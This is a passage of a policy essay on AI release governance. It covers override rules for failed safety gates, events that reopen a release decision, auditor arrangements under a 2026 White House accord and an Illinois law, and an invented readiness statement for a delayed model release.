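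American nuclear regulations let operators depart from the conditions of their licence in an emergency, but only if they need to do so immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly protect it equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. An AI developer could similarly allow an override only if it would lead to less expected harm than every option that respects the gate, including delay and withdrawal. Lost revenue would not count as harm.

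A narrow override is probably better than none. If a result is absurd and people have no legitimate way to override it, they may change the gate or the measurement, which is harder for others to see.

The approval should come from outside the team that wants to launch. Staff at the nuclear commission need approval from its most senior staff official to depart from the Action Matrix, and they have to inform the commissioners. A developer could require signatures from both the chief executive and a board member with no role in the product.

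The record of an override should state which gate failed and by how much, why the permitted options were worse, who disagreed, what temporary protections apply, and when the override ends. The signatories should have this record and those of all earlier overrides of the same gate when they decide.

Repeated overrides need a stricter rule. A developer could allow one override per gate and require the full board to approve any renewal. After a second override, the developer would have to repair the control or openly propose a different gate. It should also publish how many gate failures ended in an override, because a gate that is overridden every time isn't stopping any releases.

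Lonkar suggests evaluating people who review a machine's output by counting the errors they catch, the errors they accept, the correct results they spoil and the unclear cases they pass on. A developer could similarly revisit each override after a year to check whether the evidence had supported the reasons for it.

### Expiry dates and events that reopen the decision

A release decision should expire because the risk changes even when the controls don't. If serious attempts at misuse doubled every year, a misuse risk of 0.6% would reach the 1% limit after about nine months. An expiry date six months after release would leave some time to test again. If nobody renewed the decision by that date, access would automatically narrow to vetted customers.

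Some events should reopen the decision earlier:

- somebody finds an attack that gets past refusal training, filters and monitoring together
- an intruder reaches the computers that hold the weights
- new tests show that the model can give more dangerous help than the developer assumed
- the developer changes the model, a safeguard or the way customers get access
- staff find that some traffic has bypassed a control

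For each event, the developer should decide beforehand who has to act, how quickly, and whether the service stays open in the meantime. Otherwise the people on duty will have to settle these questions during an incident.

### Who signs and who checks in December 2026

Leaders at the main American developers still sign the release decisions. Two recent arrangements add outside auditors, but neither requires the auditor to say whether a particular release is ready.

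The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The Taiwanese news report *川普與科技業簽AI安全自律協議，稽核責任如何落實？* (林, 2026) gives the fullest description of the text.

Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, and an outside auditor or assessor checks this independently. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. According to 林, the accord doesn't set a common pass score, an audit frequency or a penalty for breaking the commitments, and it doesn't require approval before release. It also doesn't require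 public reports or say who chooses the auditor.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. They will form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

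The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards, so an auditor may at first have little to audit against. If each company also writes its own standards, a favourable audit will show only that the controls meet the minimum the company chose.

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers, the law's term for the biggest makers of advanced models, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and, if not, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary.

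This conclusion is about compliance, so a developer could receive a good one while following a framework with weak gates. The word "substantially" also leaves room for good results to offset bad ones. According to Skadden's summary of the rule, auditors have to explain deviations only if they find that the developer did not substantially comply. An auditor who regarded poor weight security as one lapse among many good results might not have to mention it.

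American rules for auditing companies' financial controls are stricter on this point. An auditor who finds even one material weakness can't call the controls effective. A material weakness is a fault that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed, and several smaller faults can together count as one. Another control can make up for a fault only if it would prevent or catch the error. An AI auditor could use the same form by naming each gate, stating whether the release met it and listing what the auditor didn't examine.

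Illinois protects the auditor's independence. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the law, adds that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor must have access to the necessary materials.

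It is less clear who could do the work. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor with an obvious interest in the matter calls for rules under the White House accord so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones. Better rules would not solve the measurement problem, though. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

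### A readiness statement for the invented release

A developer can put the decision and its reasons on one page, so that the people who sign it and those who check it see the same information. Everything in this statement is invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Release | Public access to the model through an online service, with the weights on the developer's own machines |
| Verdict on 5 December 2026 | Not ready. Delay the release and move the weights to isolated storage today |
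| Deciding reason | Weight security scores 30 and fails its gate of 50. Seven of 10 simulated thefts succeeded, and no other control blocks that route |
| Other scores | Refusal training 90, message filters 85, account monitoring 80, identity checks 70, incident response 75, capability testing 85, independent review 85 |
| Average | 75, for information only. It can't offset the failed gate |
| Yearly risk if released | Misuse 0.6% (limit 1%), theft 2.0% (limit 1%), total 2.6% (limit 2%) |
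| Restricted release | Rejected, because vetting customers would leave the theft risk at 2.0% |
| Largest uncertainties | How often capable thieves will try, and whether 5% is the right share of attempts that pass all three service safeguards |
| What would change the verdict | After repairs, the defences stop at least 17 of 20 independent simulated thefts. This would show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 65%, enough to meet the gate and the theft limit. The other results must also still hold |
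| What would not change it | Higher scores on the other seven controls, or a competitor's launch |
| Overrides | None requested and none granted before |
| Expiry | The test results expire on 5 June 2027, or earlier if the model or a safeguard changes, or if an attack gets past all three service safeguards |
| Signed by | The chief executive and the head of safety |
| Checked by | An outside auditor, who held a dated copy of the gates and limits before testing began and watched the theft exercise |
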